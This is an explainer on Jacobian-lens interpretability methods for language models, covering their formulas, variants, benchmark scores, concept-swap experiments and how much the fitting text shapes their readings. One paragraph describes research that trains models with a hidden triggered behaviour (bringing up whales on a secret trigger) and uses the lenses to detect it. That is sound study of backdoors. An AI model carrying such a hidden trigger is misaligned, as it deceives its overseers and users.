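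*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study safety-related content, describes an estimate that takes less computation. Each backward pass starts from a random vector c instead of a single entry of the final state, and returns g = Jᵀc. Multiplying every entry of g by every entry of c gives a full matrix, g cᵀ, whose average over many random vectors approaches Jᵀ. In the toy model, c = (1, 1) gives [ −1 −1 ; 1 1 ] and c = (1, −1) gives [ 1 −1 ; 1 −1 ]. Their average is [ 0 −1 ; 1 0 ], which is Jᵀ. Each pass gives a noisy estimate of the whole matrix instead of one exact row, and when the vectors are drawn at random, the errors cancel only gradually.

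According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Anthropic's code differs from the formula in two ways. It sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them as the formula does, and it skips the first 16 positions of each prompt. Those early positions often act as attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention regardless of what they contain, and their hidden states are unusual.

Whether the sum matters depends on how one reads the formula's average. If every pair of positions counts equally, the sum is the average times a constant for sequences of the same length, and the final normalisation removes the constant. If one instead averages over later positions separately for each t, the sum and the average weight positions differently. In a 128-token sequence, position 17 affects 112 final states, including its own, and position 128 affects only its own. The sum therefore includes 112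 times as many terms from position 17 as from position 128, while the separate averages give both positions the same total weight.

### Why average over many contexts?

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to output a word and how it uses the corresponding concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over contexts to isolate the general tendency. They describe the resulting words as ones the model is poised to output if the occasion arises.

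The toy model can show the effect. Suppose its middle state (0, 2) really does represent Mars. In one prompt out of ten, the text asks for the planet's colour and the later layers rotate the state towards "red". In the other nine, the text is about to name the planet, and the later layers leave the state unchanged. The averaged matrix is

0.9 × [ 1 0 ; 0 1 ] + 0.1 × [ 0 1 ; −1 0 ] = [ 0.9 0.1 ; −0.1 0.9 ]

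This matrix turns (0, 2) into (0.2, 1.8), which gives "Mars" 81.7% and "red" 16.5%. The lens gives the same reading on the colour prompt, even though the model answers "red" there. A Jacobian from the colour prompt alone would rank "red" first.

The result, and so what counts as a general tendency, depends on how common each use is in the fitting corpus. If nine out of ten prompts asked for the colour, the averaged matrix would decode the same state as "red".

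### Jacobians and regression

The review explains why a Jacobian might show intermediate concepts better than a map fitted by regression. When a middle layer contains "basketball", regression predicts what the final state will usually contain, including anything that later layers tend to compute from it. A Jacobian measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of "basketball", too small to trigger that further processing.

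But there is a case in which the two methods agree exactly. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average of the present and future final states as a function f of the current hidden state h. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. The right-hand side is the least-squares regression matrix, which ridge regression also gives when its penalty is zero and both sets of states have their means subtracted.

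In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues do include an error term for departures from the Gaussian case. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they found that this error and the error from nonlinearity are both smaller in layers closer to the output. They suggest that these errors explain why the lens works poorly in early layers.

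An average derivative can differ greatly from a regression slope. Suppose a value in the hidden state is always close to either 0 or 10, and the model's later layers convert values near 0 to 0 and values near 10 to 1. A small change to the value doesn't affect the result in either case, so the average derivative is zero, while a regression line has a slope of 0.1. The Jacobian lens uses the average derivative, so it would miss this value even though the model's output depends on it.

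Even if the states are Gaussian, regression can also pick up associations that aren't causal, because the final state depends on the whole prompt and not only on the hidden state under study. Suppose texts about basketball often mention Chicago earlier on, and later layers copy "Chicago" from there. Regression would associate the basketball state with "Chicago" because the two occur together. A Jacobian holds the earlier text fixed, so nudging the basketball state doesn't change what the model copies. The Jacobian lens is causal in this sense, but it measures only the effects of very small changes.

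### What cancels in the average

The average of several matrices may not resemble any of them. If the later layers rotate a state by 90 degrees clockwise in half of all contexts and 90 degrees anticlockwise in the other half, the average is the zero matrix. The lens would then show nothing, even though the state strongly affects every output. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the averaged matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, differed from those of the individual Jacobians.

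They describe what survives the averaging by splitting the lens's response to a direction v into three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the response. The other two factors, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ measures how much of the response remains after averaging over later positions, and ρ_c measures how much remains after averaging over contexts. In the rotation example, ρ_c is zero.

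The lens therefore favours information whose effect is large, stays similar as the text continues, and is consistent across contexts. A document's topic is a good candidate because it affects many later words in a similar way. A word's grammatical type matters over a much shorter stretch of text. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" changes how the model must use many other concepts, so effects that are consistent elsewhere may reverse.

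Ostrow and colleagues tested this account on artificial sequences with hidden variables whose persistence and rate of change they could set. They applied the lens to an ideal statistical predictor and to a small transformer, and the lens's response changed as their formula predicted. Both are much simpler than a language model, but they allow a direct test because the right answer is known in advance.

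The same analysis suggests other lenses. The ordinary average over later positions favours effects that stay constant. Multiplying each position's contribution by an oscillation of frequency ω would favour effects that vary at that frequency. Ostrow and colleagues call these variants ω-J-lenses, and ω = 0 gives the ordinary average.

### Choices in the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues tested several ways of computing the Jacobian lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how often each lens ranked a known intermediate concept near the top, and how much the model's output changed when they removed the matching direction. The results were fairly similar across methods.

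The published formula takes the derivative of the final state, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier. Including the last layer sometimes added noisy words to the readings, possibly because that layer specialises in adjusting next-token probabilities. Stopping at the penultimate layer and averaging over samples slightly improved the recovery of intermediate concepts.

Another choice is whether the derivative should include changes in attention. An attention head first computes how much weight to give each earlier position, using vectors called queries and keys, and then copies information from those positions. An ordinary derivative covers both steps, so it includes any effect a nudge has on where later positions attend. Researchers can instead block derivatives through the queries and keys, which holds the attention pattern fixed and leaves only the copying. This version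 sometimes found directions with a larger effect on the model's output.

The Jacobians from different positions and prompts sometimes include extreme values, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried the median of each entry instead of the mean. The median limits the influence of rare extremes, but it also discards any strong effect that occurs in fewer than half the samples. They also considered dropping prompts with unusually large Jacobians and positions with unusually large hidden states.

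The range of later positions seems to matter more. The review reports that versions measuring only a state's effect on its own position did only slightly better than the logit lens, and it attributes most of the Jacobian lens's advantage to later positions. For example, a model that has just read "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" long before that word is likely to appear in its output. Counting only the next token would give that information little weight. The review also notes that Gurnee and colleagues found even the single-position version gave better readings than the logit lens in some earlier layers, an improvement their scores may not capture.

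### A few positions dominate

Yan and colleagues investigated which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. They define the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian:

E(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t‖²

The total energy was higher in early layers, whose states go through more computation afterward. In every layer, a small share of pairs held most of the energy, and the energy became more concentrated with depth.

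The high-energy pairs formed two patterns. In the first, t′ was equal or close to t, so the hidden state mainly affected the next few predictions. Yan and colleagues call this pattern the short horizon. It was especially prominent in later layers. In the second, a single position affected many later positions or was affected by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues call such positions sparse concept positions when they recur across prompts and coincide with interpretable tokens.

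The Jacobian lens has a short horizon, even though its definition sums over all pairs of positions. Large Jacobians contribute more to this sum, so nearby positions can strongly influence the matrix even when they make up a small share of the pairs. In a 128-token sequence without its first 16 positions, for example, fewer than 2% of the 6,328 possible pairs match a position with itself.

Ostrow and colleagues instead emphasise that the lens favours effects which persist through the text. The two accounts are compatible, because a short-range effect can be large and a long-range effect can add up consistently over many positions. Their definitions also differ, because the formula that Ostrow and colleagues analyse starts one position after t. It therefore leaves out the effect on the state's own position, which is often among the largest in Yan and colleagues' measurements.

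Yan and colleagues then built a lens from only the 10 to 20% of positions with the highest energy, and it recovered intermediate concepts significantly better. They also tried to separate the short-horizon readings from the concept readings, either by removing the pairs near t′ = t or by keeping only those pairs, but this failed because the two kinds of reading improved or declined together.

A large Jacobian is not always informative, even though this filter works. A position can have a large Jacobian because it carries an important concept or because its derivatives are unstable, and energy alone does not distinguish between the two. Anthropic's code drops the first 16 positions because they are unusual, and Gurnee and colleagues considered dropping outliers for the same reason.

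### The R-lens

The Jacobian lens often gives unreadable output in early layers. *R-lens*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, attributes part of this to errors that build up as the backward pass goes through the layers. It changes the derivatives of a few components, following layer-wise relevance propagation, and keeps the rest of the method the same.

The changes address a mismatch in the lens, which multiplies the whole hidden state by a derivative that describes only small changes. The mismatch doesn't matter for linear components, where the slope times the input equals the output, but it does for three kinds of nonlinear component.

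Normalisation is the clearest case. Doubling a state leaves its normalised version unchanged, so multiplying the derivative of normalisation by the state gives zero, even though the real output is not zero. The R-lens treats the number that normalisation divides by as a constant, so the same multiplication gives the correct output.

The second case is the SiLU function, which multiplies a number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = 2, the factor is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The ordinary slope at that point is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18. If the factor is held fixed, the slope is 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1.76, the same as the output.

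The third is multiplication of two values, which occurs in the MLPs of most recent models. If the values are 3 and 4, the output is 12, but multiplying each value by its slope and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The R-lens halves each contribution so that the total is 12. It leaves attention and the linear components unchanged and adds negligible computation.

The result is no longer the average effect of a small change, so the causal interpretation of the Jacobian lens does not directly apply. But the readings improved on all but the smallest models tested, as measured by how often a known intermediate concept appeared in the top ten words, averaged over layers. The gain was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues found a similar advantage with their own method for reading phrases of several tokens. Across five models, their method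 ranked the right phrase in the top ten 54.5% of the time when built on the R-lens and 36.6% when built on the Jacobian lens.

In one example, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi", while the Jacobian lens does not show it until layer 14. The post concludes that early layers do contain such concepts. However, the R-lens's matrix includes the average behaviour of all the later layers. Like the tuned lens with "Los" and "Angeles", the R-lens itself may link "sushi" to "Japan", even if the early state represents only sushi.

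The post also tested whether the model uses these directions, with 30 questions that required an intermediate step. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept from the first half of the layers reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's direction. This is good evidence that the directions affect the answer. But if the early state represents only sushi, removing the "Japan" direction could reduce accuracy by removing part of "sushi", so the test does not show when the model identifies the country.

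### The J++-lens

The Jacobian lens gives equal weight to every position it averages over, including those with very noisy derivatives. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++-lens to reduce the influence of those positions. It uses the R-lens's modified backward pass and also selects among groups of positions.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the steps. A clustering algorithm sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight groups of similar states. The program averages the Jacobians within each group, which gives eight matrices J₁ to J₈, and combines them with fitted weights:

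J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The weights are chosen so that the lens shows known intermediate steps on a set of test prompts. For example, when a prompt asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should show "heart". Weighting each group by its share of all positions would give the ordinary average again. Groups with incoherent readings receive small or negative weights, and in practice the weighting mainly discards these groups. A further filter removes irrelevant words that keep appearing. The groups are used only during fitting, so a reading still needs only one matrix per layer.

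Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++-lens shows intermediate steps more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. Some improvement on this kind of task is expected, since the weights were fitted to it. The J++-lens has less room to overfit than a tuned lens, because fitting sets only eight numbers per layer rather than millions. But the weights can't separate useful positions from noisy ones in the same group, and they may favour the kinds of intermediate step that the test prompts contain.

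Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the lenses on a different task. They trained models to show a hidden behaviour, such as bringing up whales in response to a secret trigger, and used the lenses to decode how training had changed the models' weights. The J++-lens placed a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. It ranked such words higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11 settings and higher than the logit lens did in all 12. The ordinary Jacobian lens often raised the same unrelated words in many layers, which pushed the right word down in the combined ranking. All the models came from Qwen3.5-4B. When the researchers decoded changes in hidden states instead of weights, the J++-lens helped with only some behaviours.

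## Which lens shows what the model is working out, and which only what it will say?

People use lenses to predict a model's output early or to see the intermediate concepts it uses to reach its answer. These purposes can conflict, because an answer that appears too early pushes the intermediate concepts out of view. For example, when a model has to name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, seeing "red" at a middle layer helps predict the output, while seeing "Mars" helps show how the model reaches it.

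Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses for both purposes, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens was the best at showing intermediate concepts and the worst at predicting the output. The tuned lens was the reverse.

### Three lenses on one prompt

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by how far through the model they lie, as a percentage. On a prompt with the intermediate concept "Mars" and the answer "red", the Jacobian lens's top word is "color", then "Mars" in later layers, and finally "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards, though "Mars" may still appear further down its list.

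The same faults appear on other prompts. When the prompt is the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the Jacobian lens returns a coherent series of concepts, the logit lens returns mostly noise, and the tuned lens returns the next letter of the sequence.

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, then shows the most likely token of that kind. Similarly, a trained matrix can turn "Los" into "Angeles" before the model does. They chose these prompts to illustrate the faults, so the examples don't show how common the faults are.

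### How often does each lens find the concept?

To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept in advance. Each concept is a single token. They picked one position in each prompt, read every layer there, and calculated

pass@k = share of known intermediate concepts that appear among the lens's top k tokens at any layer

If the best rank that "Mars" reaches at any layer is 3, it counts towards pass@5 but not pass@1. Each lens's overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 therefore raises the score as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1.

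On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the multihop and association sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. In those two sets the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token shows nothing useful.

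*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, gives scores on the same six sets for a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Most of the example concepts in the table come from *R-lens*, which used similar prompts.

| Prompt set | Example of a concept to find | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | "restaurant", after the misspelling "resturant" | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 21, in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 0.638 | 0.242 |
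| Multihop | "Mars", when the question is the planet's colour | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | "small", when the prompt asks in Spanish for the opposite of "big" | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | "fame", in a passage about strangers pointing and holding up phones | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | "dog", as a planned rhyme for "fog" | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens scores higher on every set here too, though both lenses are close to zero on the last two. A model this small may not plan rhymes or name the theme of a passage, in which case no lens could find the concept. The Jacobian lens also leads in only part of the network. It gave the better rank for only 15.8% of the concepts in the early layers, compared with 59.5% at layer 17 of 24, where it did best.

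Pass@k doesn't penalise wrong words. With k = 10 and 25 layers, a lens can return up to 250 different words, and a single correct one counts as success. The score measures how often a lens finds a concept that someone already knows to look for, not how often a word in a reading is correct. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts that the Jacobian lens beats the logit lens, but expects many false positives and asks for data on how frequent they are.

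A concept can also appear in a lens's readout when the model doesn't use it. In one of the tutorial's examples, the small Qwen model is prompted in French for the season after summer. The Jacobian lens ranks "season" near the top around layer 16, while the logit lens ranks it below 999th. But the model gives "année" (year) a probability of 67% and the correct "automne" (autumn) only 2.3%.

### Agreement with the output

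The order reverses when the lenses are compared on agreement with the model's own prediction. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the tuned lens was closest to the output at every depth. The Jacobian lens had the highest KL divergence through most of the network, above even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature of the method, because they did not design it to anticipate the output.

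A lens that shows intermediate concepts should have a high KL divergence from the output, but so should a lens that shows nonsense. We therefore can't tell much from this result about how well the Jacobian lens finds concepts. Its high divergence does make it a poor choice for tasks such as stopping at an intermediate layer to save computation.

### The tuned lens in early layers

In early layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens came from the bias b_ℓ, a vector that is the same for every input. Only the first term in A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ depends on the text, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the matrix A_ℓ did almost nothing up to about layer 33. The tuned lens's direction for a token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's direction for the same token, where 1 means that they point the same way. When the researchers removed b_ℓ, the KL divergence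 between the two lenses' readings fell almost to zero.

This can happen in the toy model if A is the identity matrix and b is (20, 0). The middle states (0, 2) and (2, 0) then become (20, 2) and (22, 0), and the lens ranks "red" first for both. If "red" is the model's most common output, this lens will score well on average without using the text.

This finding adds to the doubt about Gupta and colleagues' first-layer readings on Pythia-6.9B, because a dominant bias would produce very common words for any input. But Sonnet 4.5 and Pythia are different models, so the bias may not explain those readings.

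A matrix can sometimes help at early layers even without a bias, as Yom Din and colleagues' maps did in the largest GPT-2. The difference may come from the model or from the training. Tuned-lens training starts with A as the identity and may barely change it if adjusting the bias removes most of the early error.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another at each depth of Sonnet 4.5:

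| Layers (0–100) | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Noise | Differs from the logit lens almost only by its bias | Noise |
| 38–58 | Mostly unreadable | The likely output | Starts to show intermediate concepts |
| 62–92 | Shows useful concepts and increasingly agrees with the Jacobian lens | The likely output | Intermediate concepts |
| Last few | The next token | The next token | The next token |

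The choice between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens therefore matters most between about 38% and 58% of the way through this model. Noisy readouts in the first third of the layers don't prove that those layers are empty. For example, on the token "Verona", *R-lens*, which uses a modified backward pass, ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the ordinary Jacobian lens ranks it outside the top 1,000.

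### Removing and swapping concepts

A lens can show a word even if the model never uses the matching direction. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden state and measured how much the model's output changed. On the multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction caused about twice as much KL divergence as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction.

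A large effect on the output doesn't prove that a direction stands for the right concept. The Jacobian lens's directions come from derivatives of the final state, so they may point towards whatever the later layers are most sensitive to. Removing the direction of an unrelated word might also disturb the output.

Swapping is a stricter test because it predicts a particular new answer. To exchange "spider" for "ant", the researchers measure how much of each direction the hidden state contains, and then trade the two amounts:

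h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

The columns of V are the two directions, V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps them. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new state contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two directions are usually not at right angles.

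Sonnet 4.5 normally answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but after the swap it answers "6". Across 50 two-step factual questions, swaps along Jacobian-lens directions produced the matching new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other two lenses' directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

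The swap might change the answer directly, without involving the intermediate concept, if the "spider" direction happens to overlap with the direction for "8", and "ant" with "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive, but in some of the prompts he looked at on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective, so overlap may still explain some successful swaps on that model.

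In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction for each concept without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states on prompts that implied the concept in various ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into the part that a few Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part usually held only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's Jacobian-lens directions at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. This is the best evidence that the lens finds what the model uses, since the concept directions came from another method.

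The swaps are less reliable when the model has to use one concept to answer different kinds of questions. In one test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for different facts about them, such as a country's capital or its language. The answer that matched the new concept came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly. Either the model handles small numbers some other way, or the directions for number words don't match how it represents those numbers internally.

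A lens may also correctly read a concept that the model isn't using for the task at hand. On passages in Spanish, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language that Sonnet 4.5 named and changed its author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The readings alone would not have shown which answers depended on the concept.

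Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division without choosing a concept in advance. At each position, they removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions across a band of layers, except those for words already among the model's top ten predictions. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once, perhaps because writing the steps down meant it didn't have to hold them internally.

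### A contrary result on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million) seems to contradict all this. It compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts not used in the fitting. The Jacobian lens did not do better at any of the 11 layers compared in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it did better at one of 23 layers, by a single place.

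In GPT-2 small, the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands at early layers. A coding error is unlikely to explain this gap, because the code gave exactly the logit lens's output when the identity matrix replaced J, and the derivatives agreed with direct measurements to within about one part in a million.

Most of this agrees with the original findings. The test measured agreement with the next token and didn't look for intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worse than the logit lens on that measure through most of Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 is also the model on which nostalgebraist first found that the logit lens works well, so a correction has less to improve.

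On a second measure, predicting words further ahead, the Jacobian lens did much worse than the logit lens. This result is harder to dismiss because the Jacobian lens averages over later positions and so might be expected to do well. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, its log-probability for the tokens one to five positions ahead was about 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens's, a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 in probability. In GPT-2 medium the gap grew from 5.0 nats at one position ahead to 7.3 at five, but it was smaller at every distance than in GPT-2 small.

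This is evidence against the Jacobian lens being a general predictor of what the model will soon say. It is weaker evidence against the claim about intermediate concepts, because most words in ordinary text are not concepts the model had to work out. Many are grammatical words, and Ostrow and colleagues' analysis suggests that the lens gives less weight to such short-lived information.

The small amount of fitting text is a poor explanation for the result. Raising the number of sequences from 30 to 150 made almost no difference, though the original work used 1,000. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens already beat the other two at finding concepts with only 10 prompts. Skipping the first positions of each sequence mattered far more. Skipping 32 positions lowered the average of the median ranks over the early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still much worse than the logit lens.

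The test also showed two ways in which a score based on rank can mislead. The first is that it can reward a lens for favoring common words. GPT-2's closing steps give each token a fixed extra score that doesn't depend on the hidden state, and both lenses include it. These extra scores had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency, so common tokens tended to rank higher. Removing the extra scores at the earliest layer worsened the median rank of the model's next word from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median of about 25,000, so the Jacobian lens did much worse than chance without them.

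The second is a false win. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each Jacobian matrix, the lens overtook the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, and they were fillers such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two coordinates where GPT-2 is known to have extremely large values. The lens gave nearly the same list for every text, and that list scored well because commas and spaces are often the next token.

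This problem affects pass@k less when the concept is an uncommon word, since a fixed list of commas will never contain "Mars". The GPT-2 test therefore doesn't settle whether the Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts in such small models. The results on Qwen3.5-0.8B suggest that it can in a model about twice the size of GPT-2 medium, but Qwen is also much newer.

### Other open models

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, and he reports that the core claims held. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens. Anthropic published his review with responses from neuroscientists and philosophers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft, but it didn't build Qwen.

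The Jacobian lens can show a concept at an earlier layer than the logit lens does. *J-Space* (2026) tested both on Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using a sentence about the animal that spins webs. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that Yan and colleagues' high-energy filter improved on the ordinary Jacobian lens on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B.

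The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens varies with how closely a model's middle layers match its output layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) asked models that run the same layers several times to think of a sport without naming it. In one model, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer, where the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens showed the right word at low probability, and the Jacobian lens only made it stand out more. Each result is a single reading that the paper selected as typical of the model.

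The two lenses tied on DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied how models use meaningless filler, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. One task asks for the sum of two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The model has to retrieve 74 and 6 to answer 80, but writes neither down.

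The researchers took 244 questions that the model had answered correctly and checked, at every layer and position, whether each lens's top-ranked integer was one of these hidden values. At its best layer and position, the logit lens found the first fact in 78.7% of cases and the Jacobian lens in 77.5%. The figures were 57.8% and 59.8% for the second fact, and 88.5% and 88.1% for the sum. For each value, both lenses did best at the same layer and position. These layers (50, 51 and 59) are late in the network, where Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lenses converge. When a value remains readable until the late layers, the logit lens may be enough to find it.

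A causal test that uses no lens also supported the logit lens's readings on this task. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed in one fact and copied what the model had stored for attention at the dots from the first question into the second. This moved the first question's answer from rank 88 to rank 18. Copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens often showed the differing fact produced 93% of that shift, while copying the other 41 had little effect.

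In DeepSeek V3, a Jacobian lens aimed at the final layer raises all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of the network. A number can then come near the top of a ranking of the whole vocabulary merely because it is a number, so Brauer and colleagues ranked the integers only against one another. The tutorial's lens for Qwen3.5-0.8B also aims at the final layer, so its large lead on the order-of-operations prompts may partly reflect the same effect.

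## How far does the fitting text decide which words appear?

Brauer and colleagues could trust their readings of DeepSeek V3 partly because two different lenses found the same integers. Another comparison is to fit the same kind of lens twice, on different text, and apply both versions to the same hidden states. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with English and Chinese text. On Ministral-3-8B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, the two versions ranked different tokens first on 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Versions fitted on text in the same language differed on only 1 to 10%. The paper calls this dependence on the fitting text "corpus conditionality".

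### What the matrix describes

A Jacobian lens's matrix is an average over its fitting corpus, so J_C can stand for the matrix that a corpus C gives. If a share p of the texts is English, the rest are Chinese, and all have the same length, then

J_C = p J_English + (1 − p) J_Chinese

A lens fitted on a corpus that is 90% English is therefore close to an English lens. The toy model's averaged matrix likewise decoded one state as "Mars" or "red" depending on which kind of prompt was more common.

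Matrices fitted on English and Chinese text can differ because the later layers act differently in each language. Suppose a middle layer represents the city of London. Slightly more of that concept makes the model more likely to write "London" later on in English text, and 伦敦, the Chinese name, in Chinese text. Each matrix is a correct average for its own corpus, so when the English matrix decodes a state from a Chinese prompt, it gives the words that state would tend to make the model write in English text.

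Tuned lenses and ridge maps also depend on the text used to fit them, because they learn which predictions or final states usually go with a given middle state in that text.

### Decoding one state with several lenses

He and colleagues fitted each lens by averaging the Jacobian over 100 texts in one language from C4, a large public collection of web text. In each comparison, they used different lenses to decode the same hidden states, taken at four layers from the last position of each of 80 prompts (90 in the comparison with German). They tested both Ministral and Qwen3.5-9B, and also fitted ridge maps on Qwen3.5-9B.

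The table gives the share of prompts on which two lenses ranked different tokens first. The layers, from earliest to latest, are 22, 26, 28 and 31 for Ministral and 21, 24, 26 and 29 for Qwen.

| Model | Lenses compared | Texts per lens | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | English and Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral | The same, with new texts | 100 | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
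| Ministral | Two English Jacobian | 100 | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral | Two Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese Jacobian | 300 | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen | English and German Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen | English and German Jacobian | 300 | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |
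| Qwen | English and Chinese ridge | 100 | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen | English Jacobian and English ridge | 100 | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |

The same-language rows show how much the top token changes when only the sample of texts changes. For Ministral it changes very little, so the language of the text must account for nearly all of the disagreement between the English and Chinese lenses. He and colleagues did not run same-language refits on Qwen. But tripling the number of texts should have reduced the disagreement there if sampling noise were the main cause, and the disagreement hardly changed.

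The German results show that different writing systems can't explain the disagreement. English and German share an alphabet, and He and colleagues excluded words that look alike in the two languages, but the lenses disagreed on up to 87% of prompts.

The last row compares two fitting methods on the same English text. They disagreed on about half the prompts or more at every layer, so on Qwen the choice of method can matter about as much as the choice of language.

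One prompt reads, in Chinese, "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is". At layer 26 of Qwen, the English-fitted lens ranks "London" first, while the Chinese-fitted lens ranks the Chinese word for London, 伦敦, first. Someone who used only one of these lenses might conclude that the model works in English on Chinese prompts, or that it doesn't, depending on the lens.

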